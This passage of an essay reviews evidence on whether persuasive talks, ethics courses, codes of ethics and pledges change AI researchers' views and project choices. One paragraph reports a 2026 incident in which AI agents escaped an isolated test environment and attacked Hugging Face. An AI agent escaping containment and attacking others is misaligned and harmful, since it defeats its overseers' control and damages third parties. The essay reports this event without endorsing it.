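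Readers of the results soon objected that people can like a text without changing their minds. Most of Steinhardt's series is about how AI systems change as they get bigger, and only part of the last of its four posts deals with risk. Cotra and Carlsmith argue much more directly that advanced AI could be disastrous. Researchers may have agreed with Steinhardt more because he was asking them to believe less. If one text scored six out of seven for agreement but left its readers' estimate of the risk at 2%, while another scored four and raised the estimate to 5%, the pilot would have ranked the first text higher even though only the second changed readers' estimates.

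A gentle text might still change researchers' minds, but more slowly. A researcher who accepts that larger AI systems can behave in unexpected ways could plausibly take a warning about loss of control more seriously a year later. The pilot measured only readers' immediate reactions, so testing this would require following readers for a year.

Participants could see who had written each text, so they may also have preferred those by machine-learning authors out of respect for the people rather than because of the content. An experiment that swapped the names would distinguish between these explanations. A recorded talk by Gates, who was not an AI researcher, did nearly as well as the best-rated texts, but participants knew that Gates was running the study and would pay them, so their ratings may have been generous.

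Field's survey tested persuasion better, because it assigned texts at random and included a control. Each respondent spent up to five minutes reading one of four excerpts. In the first, Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, explained the alignment problem. The second came from an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology in general, and the third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The control was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction or human-level AI. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading.

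Respondents' concern increased slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and people who read a warning responded much like those who read the control article. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four, but it didn't change their views significantly more than the others did. This fits the objection that readers can approve of an argument without changing their minds. Some comments on the readings resembled the complaints in Gates and Burns's pilot. One respondent wrote that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph" and that no scientist should do this.

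Field interprets the result as a sign that researchers hold settled worldviews that are hard to shift. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The respondents had also given their opinions a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to appear consistent. The experiment makes it unlikely that five minutes of reading transforms researchers' views, but it did not test whether a term-long ethics course could.

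The Harvard event in March 2026 was longer, with a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares, who were studying their own event, report that the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The median rose much more than the average because respondents chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from one range to another. 61% of respondents chose the same range before and after.

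People who had heard less about the arguments beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. People with different levels of familiarity had started with similar estimates, so the difference didn't arise because the better-informed were already close to 100%.

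Ten experts are too few to prove much. The organisers also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when a persuasive talk might have changed how people judged their earlier knowledge. The pattern still makes sense, because an argument can surprise someone only once. If it holds for AI researchers, a talk or pledge that repeats the standard case will have most effect on those who haven't heard it, and there are probably fewer of them now than at the time of Gates's interviews in 2022.

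### The incidents of 2026

Alarming events may persuade people whom arguments do not, and there were several in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania, citing an independent investigation, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives.

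Nobody appears to have asked the same researchers the same questions before and after these events. The AI Impacts results were published during them but date from December 2024, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% of them thought companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

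With only 103 respondents, chance alone could account for the six-point gap between the 40% and the 34% who preferred slower development in the AI Impacts survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same survey with two answers added together. A rise from a third to more than half would be too large to attribute to chance, but the questions and samples differed. AI Impacts asked which global pace would make researchers most optimistic and recruited them from a list of leading conferences and journals, whereas Cybernews also accepted researchers whose papers had not been peer reviewed.

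Some individuals have said that their views changed. In September 2026 Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But he already took the risk seriously, so his statement is evidence that he now sees it as more urgent. It doesn't show that the incidents persuaded researchers who had dismissed the risk. The incidents could even have reassured some of these researchers, because people noticed the attack and stopped it.

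AI Impacts could learn more by asking the people who answered its 2024 questions to answer them again. This kind of follow-up is feasible, since some participants in the 2019 survey had also taken part in 2016. It would show how many people had changed their minds, and whether those who were previously unconcerned had changed their views as much as the rest. The effects of the incidents and of nearly two years of more capable AI models would still be hard to separate, because researchers experienced both.

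## Ethics courses and codes of ethics

A university course can last a term, and a professional body's code of ethics applies for a whole career, so both allow more time to influence researchers than a petition or a talk does. Whether courses and codes work depends on which of at least four outcomes is considered.

Suppose a supervisor asks a doctoral student to train a face-recognition model on photographs copied from dating websites. The student's knowledge is what she could write in an exam about consent and personal data. Noticing means realizing, without a prompt, that the people in the photographs never agreed to this. Judgment is what she says she would do when given such a case on paper. Conduct is what she does when her supervisor is waiting for the results.

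A student can do well on one of these and badly on another. A written case points out an ethical problem that she might not notice in her own work, and she risks nothing by refusing on paper. Only conduct includes project choice, so it matters most to the claim that training changes what researchers work on, but it is hard to observe. Many evaluators measure none of the four and instead ask whether students enjoyed the sessions or feel more confident.

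### An experiment with the ACM's code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. It describes the code as a basis for ethical decision-making. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose. They measured how 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professional developers with at least five years' experience judged hypothetical cases.

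All the participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as its lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 of them to read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The other 90 read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted online, and four came from an earlier study of corporate codes.

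One vignette resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber, which were both developing self-driving cars. A Waymo engineer had taken code home and then left to work for Uber, and the companies later settled for $245 million. Participants could download data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or they could stay at work longer. Of the 78 people who saw the code of ethics, 68 (87%) chose to stay, as did 79 of the 90 who did not see it (88%). Because so many people chose the safer option without seeing the code of ethics, it could do little to increase that share.

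Another vignette, which left far more room for the code of ethics to change answers, was modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. About 33% of the people who saw the code of ethics were willing to write such software, compared with 31% of the others. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had apparently not looked at the full code of ethics or the company description for long did not change this result.

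### What the null result rules out

The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), is stronger than the data support. In the release, Murphy-Hill says more accurately that the researchers were "unable to find any effect".

A study can miss a real effect. With 168 people in two equal groups and one continuous outcome, the difference between the groups must be at least about 0.43 standard deviations for the study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The 0.43 is 2.8 times the square root of 1/84 + 1/84, where 84 is the size of each group and 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. If the outcome is instead a choice that 50% of the control group makes, an effect of similar size would be a rise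 to about 71% in the other group.

The actual experiment was less sensitive than that, because McNamara and colleagues tested students and professionals separately and corrected for testing 11 vignettes to limit false positives. Even before this correction, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect among professionals was about 0.55 standard deviations. If the code had raised the share choosing the better action from 50% to 60%, a test on all 168 people would have detected the change only about one time in four.

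Based on the response counts, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect in the emissions vignette runs from a 12-point fall in willingness to cheat to a 16-point rise. The code therefore probably didn't halve the number of people willing to write the software, but it could have reduced it by a quarter. A reduction of that size would be well worth having, since reading a code takes a few minutes.

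The choice of comparison group also made it harder to detect an effect of the code. Both groups had read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text added to that message. Some participants, including 39 of the professionals, already knew the code or at least knew that it existed. A company that has never mentioned ethics might see a larger change from adopting the code.

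Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. They modeled their own study design on one of those two, an experiment with business students. A small real effect could produce these mixed results, because only some studies would detect it. The effect may also vary with the code. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites research showing that frameworks such as the ACM's often lack guidance that developers can act on, which limits their influence on daily decisions.

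McNamara and colleagues did find one difference among the students. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. They suggest that teaching developers about well-known scandals may work better than giving them a code. However, the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and those who recognised the story also knew how it had ended for the company. A new experiment could test the suggestion by showing the news story to a random half of the participants and then giving everyone a similar case from a different industry.

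### Ethics teaching in computing courses

A course gives students more practice than a page of rules, and several universities now put ethics sessions inside ordinary programming classes. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes the pilot of Harvard's programme, one of the best known. Over 80% of students in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting, and in all but two classes, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later courses. These results are useful to a department that fears complaints about lost class time, but they measure satisfaction, and students can enjoy a discussion without noticing more ethical problems afterwards.

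Northeastern University includes sessions on analysing values in its computing courses. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from these sessions, but also reports that sessions of this kind have spread faster than evidence that they work.

The University of Toronto has gone further than most in tracking how ethics teaching affects its students, and its *Publications and Presentations* page summarises three of its studies. In the first, from 2022, students became more interested in ethics and more confident about identifying and raising ethical issues after two sessions. About 840 students took part, 217 of them in the group that had the sessions, according to a reader's summary, *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*. However, the university did not assign students at random, the two groups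 differed demographically, and students who feel more confident are not necessarily more skilled.

The 2023 study found that more sessions were not necessarily better, and that a modest number spread over a degree might be enough to sustain positive attitudes. In 2024, the Toronto team asked about students' experiences in industry and research placements, which came closer to measuring whether students notice ethical issues and how they act. The results suggested that the sessions helped students recognise and deal with ethical issues, but the team wrote that it needed further assessment to be sure. Diane Horton, who leads the evaluation, was more confident when the University of Toronto announced a teaching award for the programme, saying "We have evidence that they are better able to identify ethical issues".

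That evidence includes students' own reports of how the sessions helped them, and students may credit a class for a concern they would have had anyway. A stronger test would give students with and without the training the same realistic design task, with no mention of ethics, and count how many ethical problems each group raises.

In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 American computing students and professionals through a paid online panel. Those who said they had completed a course on computing ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could handle ethical issues, and more likely to believe that workplaces respond when someone raises a concern. After adjustment for age, gender, ethnicity and student status, the standardised coefficients were 0.30 and 0.27 respectively (0 means no relationship).

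The same people were also more inclined towards techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social problems (a coefficient of 0.17). For example, they tended to agree more that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how it was collected. Padiyath and colleagues worry that courses may present ethical problems as technical puzzles. If so, some of the extra confidence could be misplaced, because a developer who thinks every bias has a technical fix has less reason to question the project itself. Some or all of these differences could also be a selection effect.

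Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience whether they had encountered an ethical concern at work and, if so, whether they had acted on it. Those who had acted scored higher on confidence and belief in workplaces' responsiveness, with coefficients of 0.16 and 0.21. The paper does not report whether people who had taken a course were more likely to act. If courses raise these scores and higher scores lead to action, multiplying the coefficients for each route gives a link between courses and action of only about 0.05. This rough calculation ignores any other way a course might work. Padiyath and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction could be the reverse, because people may become more confident after speaking up.

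In this survey, "acting" included anything from talking to a colleague to refusing to work on a project. Combining these makes sense for a general measure of ethical behaviour, but project choice needs a separate question, because someone who mentioned a concern to a colleague and then built the product would count as having acted.

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports much larger gains among people who discussed ethical problems in technology design in groups with AI agents. Participants' scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. These survey scales come closest to measuring whether people notice ethical issues. But participants had just discussed ethics and knew what the second survey was about, which may have affected their answers. One participant also said that just having the chance to discuss ethics made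 them more aware of ethical issues. Testing participants again six months later, on an unrelated design task, would show how much of the gain lasts.

Berry's *Ethics Test Results Before and After Ethics Training* reports that learning ethics had no effect on how students on a computers-and-society course scored on a measure of "ethicality". In some ways, the students became slightly more expedient. A single course is weak evidence, but before-and-after tests usually favour finding that a course worked. The students may have learned to see more sides of each case and stopped giving the textbook answer.

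### Training tied to research practice

AI researchers often receive ethics training as part of their research training rather than in a programming class. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health began to require training in the responsible conduct of research in 1989, and the National Science Foundation followed in 1997. Bezuidenhout and Ratti (2024), in *Character comes from practice*, draw on a review by Chen to explain why the results of this training are hard to compare. Some courses are meant to make researchers follow rules and others to change their character, and institutions evaluate them in different ways. An average effect across all courses would mix exam scores on plagiarism with changes in attitude, and would be weak evidence of how researchers behave.

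Bezuidenhout and Ratti also think that compulsory training teaches researchers to see ethics as paperwork. They teach an alternative at the CODATA-RDA summer schools, which give two weeks of data science training to early-career researchers, many of them from poorer countries. Students get five hours of formal ethics teaching, plus short exercises after each technical module. After learning to use GitHub, a platform for sharing code, they discover that American sanctions restrict access for researchers in some countries. They then vote on whether this is a reason not to use it and discuss the result. The options range from "it's not my problem" to the view that shutting researchers out is unjust.

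The exercises are based on the theory that people develop good judgment the way they develop technical skills, by practising it in ordinary tasks. Bezuidenhout and Ratti accept that two weeks can only start this process, and they report no measurements of what students learned or did later. The theory also suits frequent decisions better than rare ones. A data scientist may clean hundreds of datasets and could make a habit of checking whom each one leaves out. The same person will choose a thesis topic once and an employer perhaps five or six times, and so has little chance to form a habit of choosing projects well.

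A doctoral programme in health data science at the University of Oxford includes ethics in the design of students' research. It is meant to get them to ask what they should do as well as what they can do. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes three lecture courses, on data governance, current ethical topics and responsible innovation. First-year students also complete two group challenges and two individual projects, and must assess the ethical impact of each. Halfway through the second year, while designing their doctoral research, they present a further ethical assessment to their supervisors and classmates.

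The evidence that this works consists of reflections by two students, who are the paper's first two authors. One describes learning to look for ethical problems at every stage, from the purpose of a study to the risk of accidentally publishing a password with its code. The other found that many discussions ended without an answer, and came to rely on an idea of "being reasonable", which combines instinct, the views of informed peers and a weighing of harms. Neither student reports abandoning a project because of the training. Yuan and colleagues say it is too early to know whether the training produces more responsible researchers.

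The programme already creates records that could help answer the question. An evaluator could compare students' first proposals with their final projects and count how many changed their aim, their data or only the wording of their assessment. Doctoral projects change for many reasons, so the evaluator would also need proposals from a similar programme without the ethics requirement.

### Mittelstadt's argument

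Even graduates of an excellent ethics course work for employers who may not want what the course taught. This problem is central to Mittelstadt's criticism of AI ethics in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 initiatives had published principles, and reviewers had noticed that many of them resembled the four principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that this resemblance doesn't mean principles will guide AI developers as they guide doctors, because medical principles depend on conditions that AI development lacks.

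Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient better, and the law obliges doctors to act in the patient's interest. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company that sells software for screening job applicants may want it to be cheap while the applicants want it to be fair, and the company's employees have duties to the shareholders. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals face financial pressure too, but he thinks strict regulation prevents it from overriding patients' interests to the same degree.

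Doctors also inherit standards that their profession has revised over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers abused the trust of men with syphilis. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems affect. The codes of their largest professional associations are short and theoretical by comparison.

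Because AI development lacks proven methods for applying principles, two well-meaning teams can endorse "fairness" and still build incompatible systems. One might want equal error rates for every group, while the other wants the same rule for every individual. Hospitals have ethics committees, written policies and earlier cases to help settle such disputes. AI developers mostly have to interpret the principles themselves, and Mittelstadt expects commercial pressure to influence how they do it.

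Finally, a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the licence to practise, whereas a programmer expelled from the ACM can go on working as before. These gaps make each other worse because developers who lack a shared aim will interpret a vague principle differently, and without accountability nobody can make them accept a better interpretation.

The argument is convincing against the view that publishing principles is enough. It doesn't show that principles achieve nothing, or that AI needs all four of medicine's supports before principles can help. Medicine and AI differ in so many ways that comparing them can't reveal which differences matter most. Mittelstadt also overstates one piece of evidence when he writes that the 2018 experiment showed the ACM code had little effect on developers' "day-to-day decision-making". The experiment measured answers to hypothetical cases, and it was too small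 to rule out a moderate effect even on those answers.

### Codes that work through institutions

A code of ethics might change what people do without changing their views. McNamara and colleagues mention several ways this could happen. Writing a code makes managers clarify what they consider acceptable, and a company can use it to train staff. It can also give employees a reason to refuse a request. An engineer who already thinks it is wrong to hide a defect can object more safely by pointing to a rule her manager has accepted than by arguing from her own conscience.

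The 2018 experiment could not have detected this, because its fictional company had a code but no managers to appeal to, no colleagues and no penalties. The survey by Padiyath and colleagues slightly supports the idea, since people who believed that workplaces respond to ethical concerns were more likely to have acted on one.

Mittelstadt himself cites a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, on how codes affect behaviour at work. Having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture. This is the best evidence for the institutional reply, but it may partly reflect which companies choose to enforce their codes. Their managers probably cared more about ethics in the first place, and their staff might have behaved better even without one.

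The reply is therefore closer to Mittelstadt's position than it first appears. He recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police, and wants AI ethics to address the conduct of businesses as well as individuals. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) extends the comparison with medicine and emphasizes law more. It argues that bioethics succeeded because its debates shaped legislation, and that AI needs regulation as well as better training for developers.

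The main disagreement is over whether companies will enforce a code when it costs them money. Mittelstadt doubts they will, because endorsing vague principles is free and immediately improves a company's reputation. He adds that such commitments give policymakers a reason not to regulate. If he is right, an unenforced code could be worse than none, because it might delay a law that would have changed what companies do.

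Researchers could test whether enforcement makes a code more effective by randomising enforcement instead of the text. A group of companies or university departments would all adopt the same code, and half, chosen at random, would also appoint someone with the power to stop a project and protect staff who object. Researchers could then compare how many projects each half changed or dropped. Few companies would volunteer, and those that did would probably already be willing to enforce a code.

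## How a promise could bind the person who makes it

People often don't act on views they sincerely hold. *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, 1992) cites a 1972 study in which 94% of 500 interviewees were in favour of removing litter, but only 2% picked up litter the experimenter had left outside. A code of ethics may not close this gap, because an employer or professional body writes it and the employee may never have agreed to it. A pledge is the signer's own promise, so it might change what she does even if nobody enforces it. Psychologists and economists have suggested several ways this could happen, each of which depends on a different condition.

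### Discomfort at breaking one's word

A signer who thinks both "I keep my promises" and "I am breaking one" can experience cognitive dissonance. People can ease this discomfort by changing either what they do or what they think. Suppose a researcher has signed a pledge against dangerous work, and a company then offers her a job training larger models. She could turn the job down, or she could take it and decide that this company is careful, so the pledge doesn't cover its models. Dissonance will change her conduct only if she cares about the pledge's aim, notices the conflict, and finds it harder to explain the conflict away than to refuse the job.

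Baum took many of his examples from environmental protection, and Dickerson and colleagues tested dissonance in that field. During a drought in California, they approached 80 women walking from a university swimming pool to the showers. All 80 said they favoured saving water. The experimenters randomly divided them into four groups of 20. One group answered questions that reminded them they sometimes wasted water in the shower. Another printed their names on a flyer that told people to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" A third did both, and the last did neither. A second experimenter, who did not know which group each woman was in, timed their showers with a stopwatch.

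| Group | Average shower time | Turned the water off while soaping |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 302 seconds | 7 of 20 |
| Reminder only | 248 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Flyer only | 241 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| Reminder and flyer | 221 seconds | 14 of 20 |

Women who had both the reminder and the flyer showered for 81 seconds (27%) less than women who had neither. No other group differed significantly from the women who had neither. Dickerson and colleagues concluded that people save water when they realise they have preached something they don't practise.

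The experiment can't show that a signature needs a reminder to work. The women who signed the flyer and got the reminder did not take significantly shorter showers than those who only signed, and they turned the water off no more often. An overall analysis of the shower times found no significant effect. With 20 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 81-second drop runs from about two seconds to 160. The experiment does suggest that a brief request can change what people do a few minutes later.

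Dickerson and colleagues also describe a condom experiment that supports the combination better. Some participants recorded a speech in favour of using condoms and recalled times when they had not used one. When offered condoms at a large discount, 83% of this group bought some, significantly more than in each of the three comparison groups.

According to Stanford SPARQ's *Revealing Hypocrisy Boosts Water Conservation*, a summary of the shower experiment, the method works only when people already care about the issue. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every participant cared.

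The flyer mostly called on other people to act, and only its last line implied anything about the signer's own showers. Most of the well-known AI texts also call on others. If the dissonance explanation is right, signing a call to slow AI down could make a researcher uneasy about her own work, but only if she thinks that work is part of the problem. A signer who blames competition between companies may not think so.

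### A changed view of oneself

Making a promise might also change how the signer sees herself. Isenberg and Brauer (2014), in *Commitment and Consistency*, describe a long line of research on people's desire to act consistently with their self-concept. After signing a pledge, a researcher may come to think of herself as someone who turns down harmful projects, and then turn down one the pledge didn't mention. This would be especially valuable over a long career, because no pledge can list every future project.

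For a pledge to bind a researcher, she has to see signing it as her own choice. If her head of department was standing beside her when she signed, she can attribute her signature to pressure. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* describes an experiment that asked participants to type out an oath but let them continue without doing so, because earlier research had found that voluntary actions strengthen commitment. Most participants typed it.

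One experiment suggests that any change in self-image may be narrow. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, online workers who took an oath to tell the truth were much less likely than workers who took no oath to tell the biggest lie available, reporting ten heads from ten coin tosses, but they were about as likely to shirk. If the oath had made people see themselves as conscientious in general, they would probably have shirked less.

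### Reputation and coordination

A promise can also bind people because others may think less of them if they break it. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) distinguishes three ways a person who breaks an oath may look bad: in their own eyes, to the person they are dealing with, or to an audience. Only the first applies when nobody else knows about the promise or the breach.

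Breaking a pledge would be much more visible for some AI researchers than for others. An academic usually has to name her funders in her papers, so colleagues can notice if she takes money she had promised to refuse. A company employee on a confidential project risks much less. The 267 AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously could not lose reputation by ignoring it, though they had made no promise about their own projects. A visible breach also harms a signer's reputation only if colleagues care about it. In a department where most people think a pledge is silly, breaking it might even improve a signer's standing.

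Some researchers would refuse a project only if enough others refused it too, and a pledge could help them coordinate. Suppose a researcher gains two units of whatever she values if she and enough colleagues refuse a project she dislikes and so stop it. If she refuses and the project goes ahead, she loses the grant without stopping the project and is six units worse off. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that enough colleagues will refuse. Refusing is better for her if 2*p* is greater than 6(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above 75%. If a list of signatures raises her estimate from 50% to 80%, she will refuse, even though the list has not changed what she wants.

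Organisers could reduce the risk to early signers by having the pledge take effect only once enough people have signed, for example 80 of the 100 specialists in a field. If only 30 sign, nobody has to give anything up. A threshold does not protect signers from colleagues who sign and then take the grant, so breaches need to be visible here too.

The calculation also assumes that she would rather refuse when others do. If she most wants everyone else to refuse while she gets the money, the signatures make breaking her own promise more tempting.

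### Reminders at the moment of decision

A signer may not be thinking of her pledge when she makes the decision it was meant to influence. A reminder can help if someone knows when she will make that decision. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested this on professionals at work. Since January 2015, Dutch law has required everyone employed in the financial sector to take an oath that includes a promise to make the customer's interests central.

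In 2019 and early 2020, 51 trained auditors posed as customers at 201 branches of two Dutch banks. They said they wanted to borrow €8,000 to buy a car, although they had €12,000 in savings. A widely used Dutch calculator suggested keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so they could afford the car without a loan. A loan would have cost them fees and interest but benefited the bank.

Weitzel and Kirchler randomly assigned 67 branches to each of three versions of the visit. In one, the customer began by asking what the banker's oath was for. In another, the customer asked how the bank protected its clients' interests. In the third, the customer asked neither question.

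Advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings in 46% of the visits without an extra question. The figure was 36% (24 advisers) after the question about customers' interests and 30% (20 advisers) after the question about the oath. Only the drop to 30% was statistically significant, with *p*-values of about 0.04. The difference of four advisers between the two questions is too small to support Weitzel and Kirchler's inference that mentioning the oath did more than remind advisers of customers' interests.

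The average strength of the advice did not change significantly either. The clearest shift was towards neutral advice, which advisers gave in 18% of visits when they were first asked about the oath and 4.5% when they were not. Dutch policy experts had predicted larger effects.

Every adviser had taken the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of being reminded of it, not of taking it. The advisers also learned from the question that this customer knew about the oath and might complain. Employees can face consequences for breaking the oath, so some advisers may have acted to protect their jobs rather than out of conscience.

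Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier study with a similar loan scenario, in which an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank had no detectable effect on advice. A question just before a decision may influence that decision more than a course that ended earlier, although comparing two separate studies can't establish this. Reminders can also fail. *Moral Reminders Do Not Reduce Symptom Over-Reporting Tendencies* found no benefit from them for people reporting their symptoms.

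### Moral licensing

A promise could also make its signer behave worse. In moral licensing, a good deed or statement makes a later lapse feel permitted. A researcher might sign a letter about AI safety and then agree to skip a safety test. She may feel that she has done her share, or that nobody could now doubt she takes the risks seriously.

Licensing and a changed self-image both start with a signer who thinks "I am a responsible researcher". The difference is whether she sees her signature as an achievement or as a commitment she still has to live up to. Endorsements and calls on others therefore seem more likely than pledges to cause licensing, because they require nothing more of their signers after they sign.

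To detect licensing, experimenters need to measure something other than the promised behaviour. The online workers who had sworn to tell the truth provide a small test, because they could have compensated for their honesty by doing less work. The oath had a negligible effect on shirking, so there was no sign of licensing. This is weak evidence about what a scientist might permit herself in the year after signing a pledge.

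### How well oaths and commitments work

People cannot reliably tell from reading an oath whether it will work. A group of 44 researchers proposed, evaluated and selected the 21 oaths that Zickfeld and colleagues tested, yet 11 did not significantly improve tax compliance, though some of those may have had effects too small to detect. Neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would be most effective, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary Research Study “Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths”*, though the experts were somewhat more accurate. The organisers of an AI pledge would therefore do better to test several drafts than to choose the one that sounds most solemn.

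An oath may also work better against some breaches than others. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the chance to sign a truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages in a game from 56% to 41%, though this was only weak evidence of an effect (*p* = 0.07 in a one-sided test). The oath cut selfish lies by more than half but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. This is a bad sign for research pledges, because few scientists think they are profiting at the world's expense. A researcher who believes her model will help cure diseases may think that breaking a pledge benefits everyone.

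There is some evidence that commitments can last. Dickerson and colleagues cite studies in which people who made a public commitment used less energy for six months or more. Isenberg and Brauer claim that commitment strategies have had a lot of success in conserving resources, selling products and raising money, and they cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Lokhorst and colleagues in support. These successes are relevant to researchers but may not carry over to them, because using less energy usually saves a household money, while refusing a grant means giving up money. A meta-analysis can also overestimate an effect if researchers leave their failed experiments unpublished. Success in one field doesn't guarantee success in another, and the English trial of doctors' commitment posters found no detectable effect on antibiotic prescribing.

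### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, having people sign a statement of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, seemed an even easier way to make them honest. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people who signed at the top cheated less than people who signed at the bottom. They thought signing first made people think about ethics in time to influence their answers. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of an American car insurer. The customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which suggested they were understating their mileage less.

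Other papers cited the finding hundreds of times, and governments spent time and money applying it. Then *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new experiments with 5,794 people, and signing first did not reduce cheating in any of them. The team included all five people who wrote the 2012 paper. One experiment repeated their first laboratory study with 1,235 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect one seventh the size of the original.

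Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. Random assignment should have made such a difference almost impossible in so large a sample, so they suspected that the randomisation had failed.

In 2021 the research-integrity blog Data Colada, working with a team of anonymous researchers, presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The distances customers had supposedly driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles and then stopped, whereas most real drivers cover a moderate distance. Thousands of customers had apparently reported their mileage by hand without rounding it. Half of the earlier readings looked like copies of the other half with a small random number added, and for one set of cars the copies were in a different font. Data Colada could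 not tell from the data who was responsible. The journal announced the paper's retraction on 13 September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021).

The claim that moving the signature would make people more honest failed, but that doesn't show that promises are useless. Kristal and colleagues compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom, and they made no claim about oaths in general. *Collective Honesty?* compared signing at the top with not signing, and found that 2 of the 20 signers exaggerated their results, compared with 9 of the 23 people who didn't sign. That sample is tiny, and the experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues is much better evidence that a promise can work better than no promise.

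The evidence on self-imposed deadlines, which is relevant to pledges with a date, has also weakened. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that a psychology journal withdrew an influential 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination on 2 September 2026. A replication had failed to support the paper's findings, and Data Colada had found signs of tampering. The two retracted papers share an author, so they are not independent evidence of a wider problem. Even if a date doesn't motivate the signer, it is still useful in a pledge because other people can see when to check.

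### From one act to a research career

Most of these experiments measure one clear act within minutes of the promise. A swimmer knows what a shorter shower is, and a player in a tax game knows what she earned. But an AI researcher who has promised to avoid harmful projects may not find out for years whether a project was harmful. She might also have to give up a job to keep her pledge, whereas participants in the experiments by Kristal and colleagues could gain at most $50 by cheating.

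A research pledge could be stronger than an oath in a game. Online participants usually sign anonymously and never meet again, but researchers in the same speciality may review each other's papers for decades. Breaking a public promise could therefore harm their reputations much more, provided the pledge is worded so that colleagues can recognise a breach.

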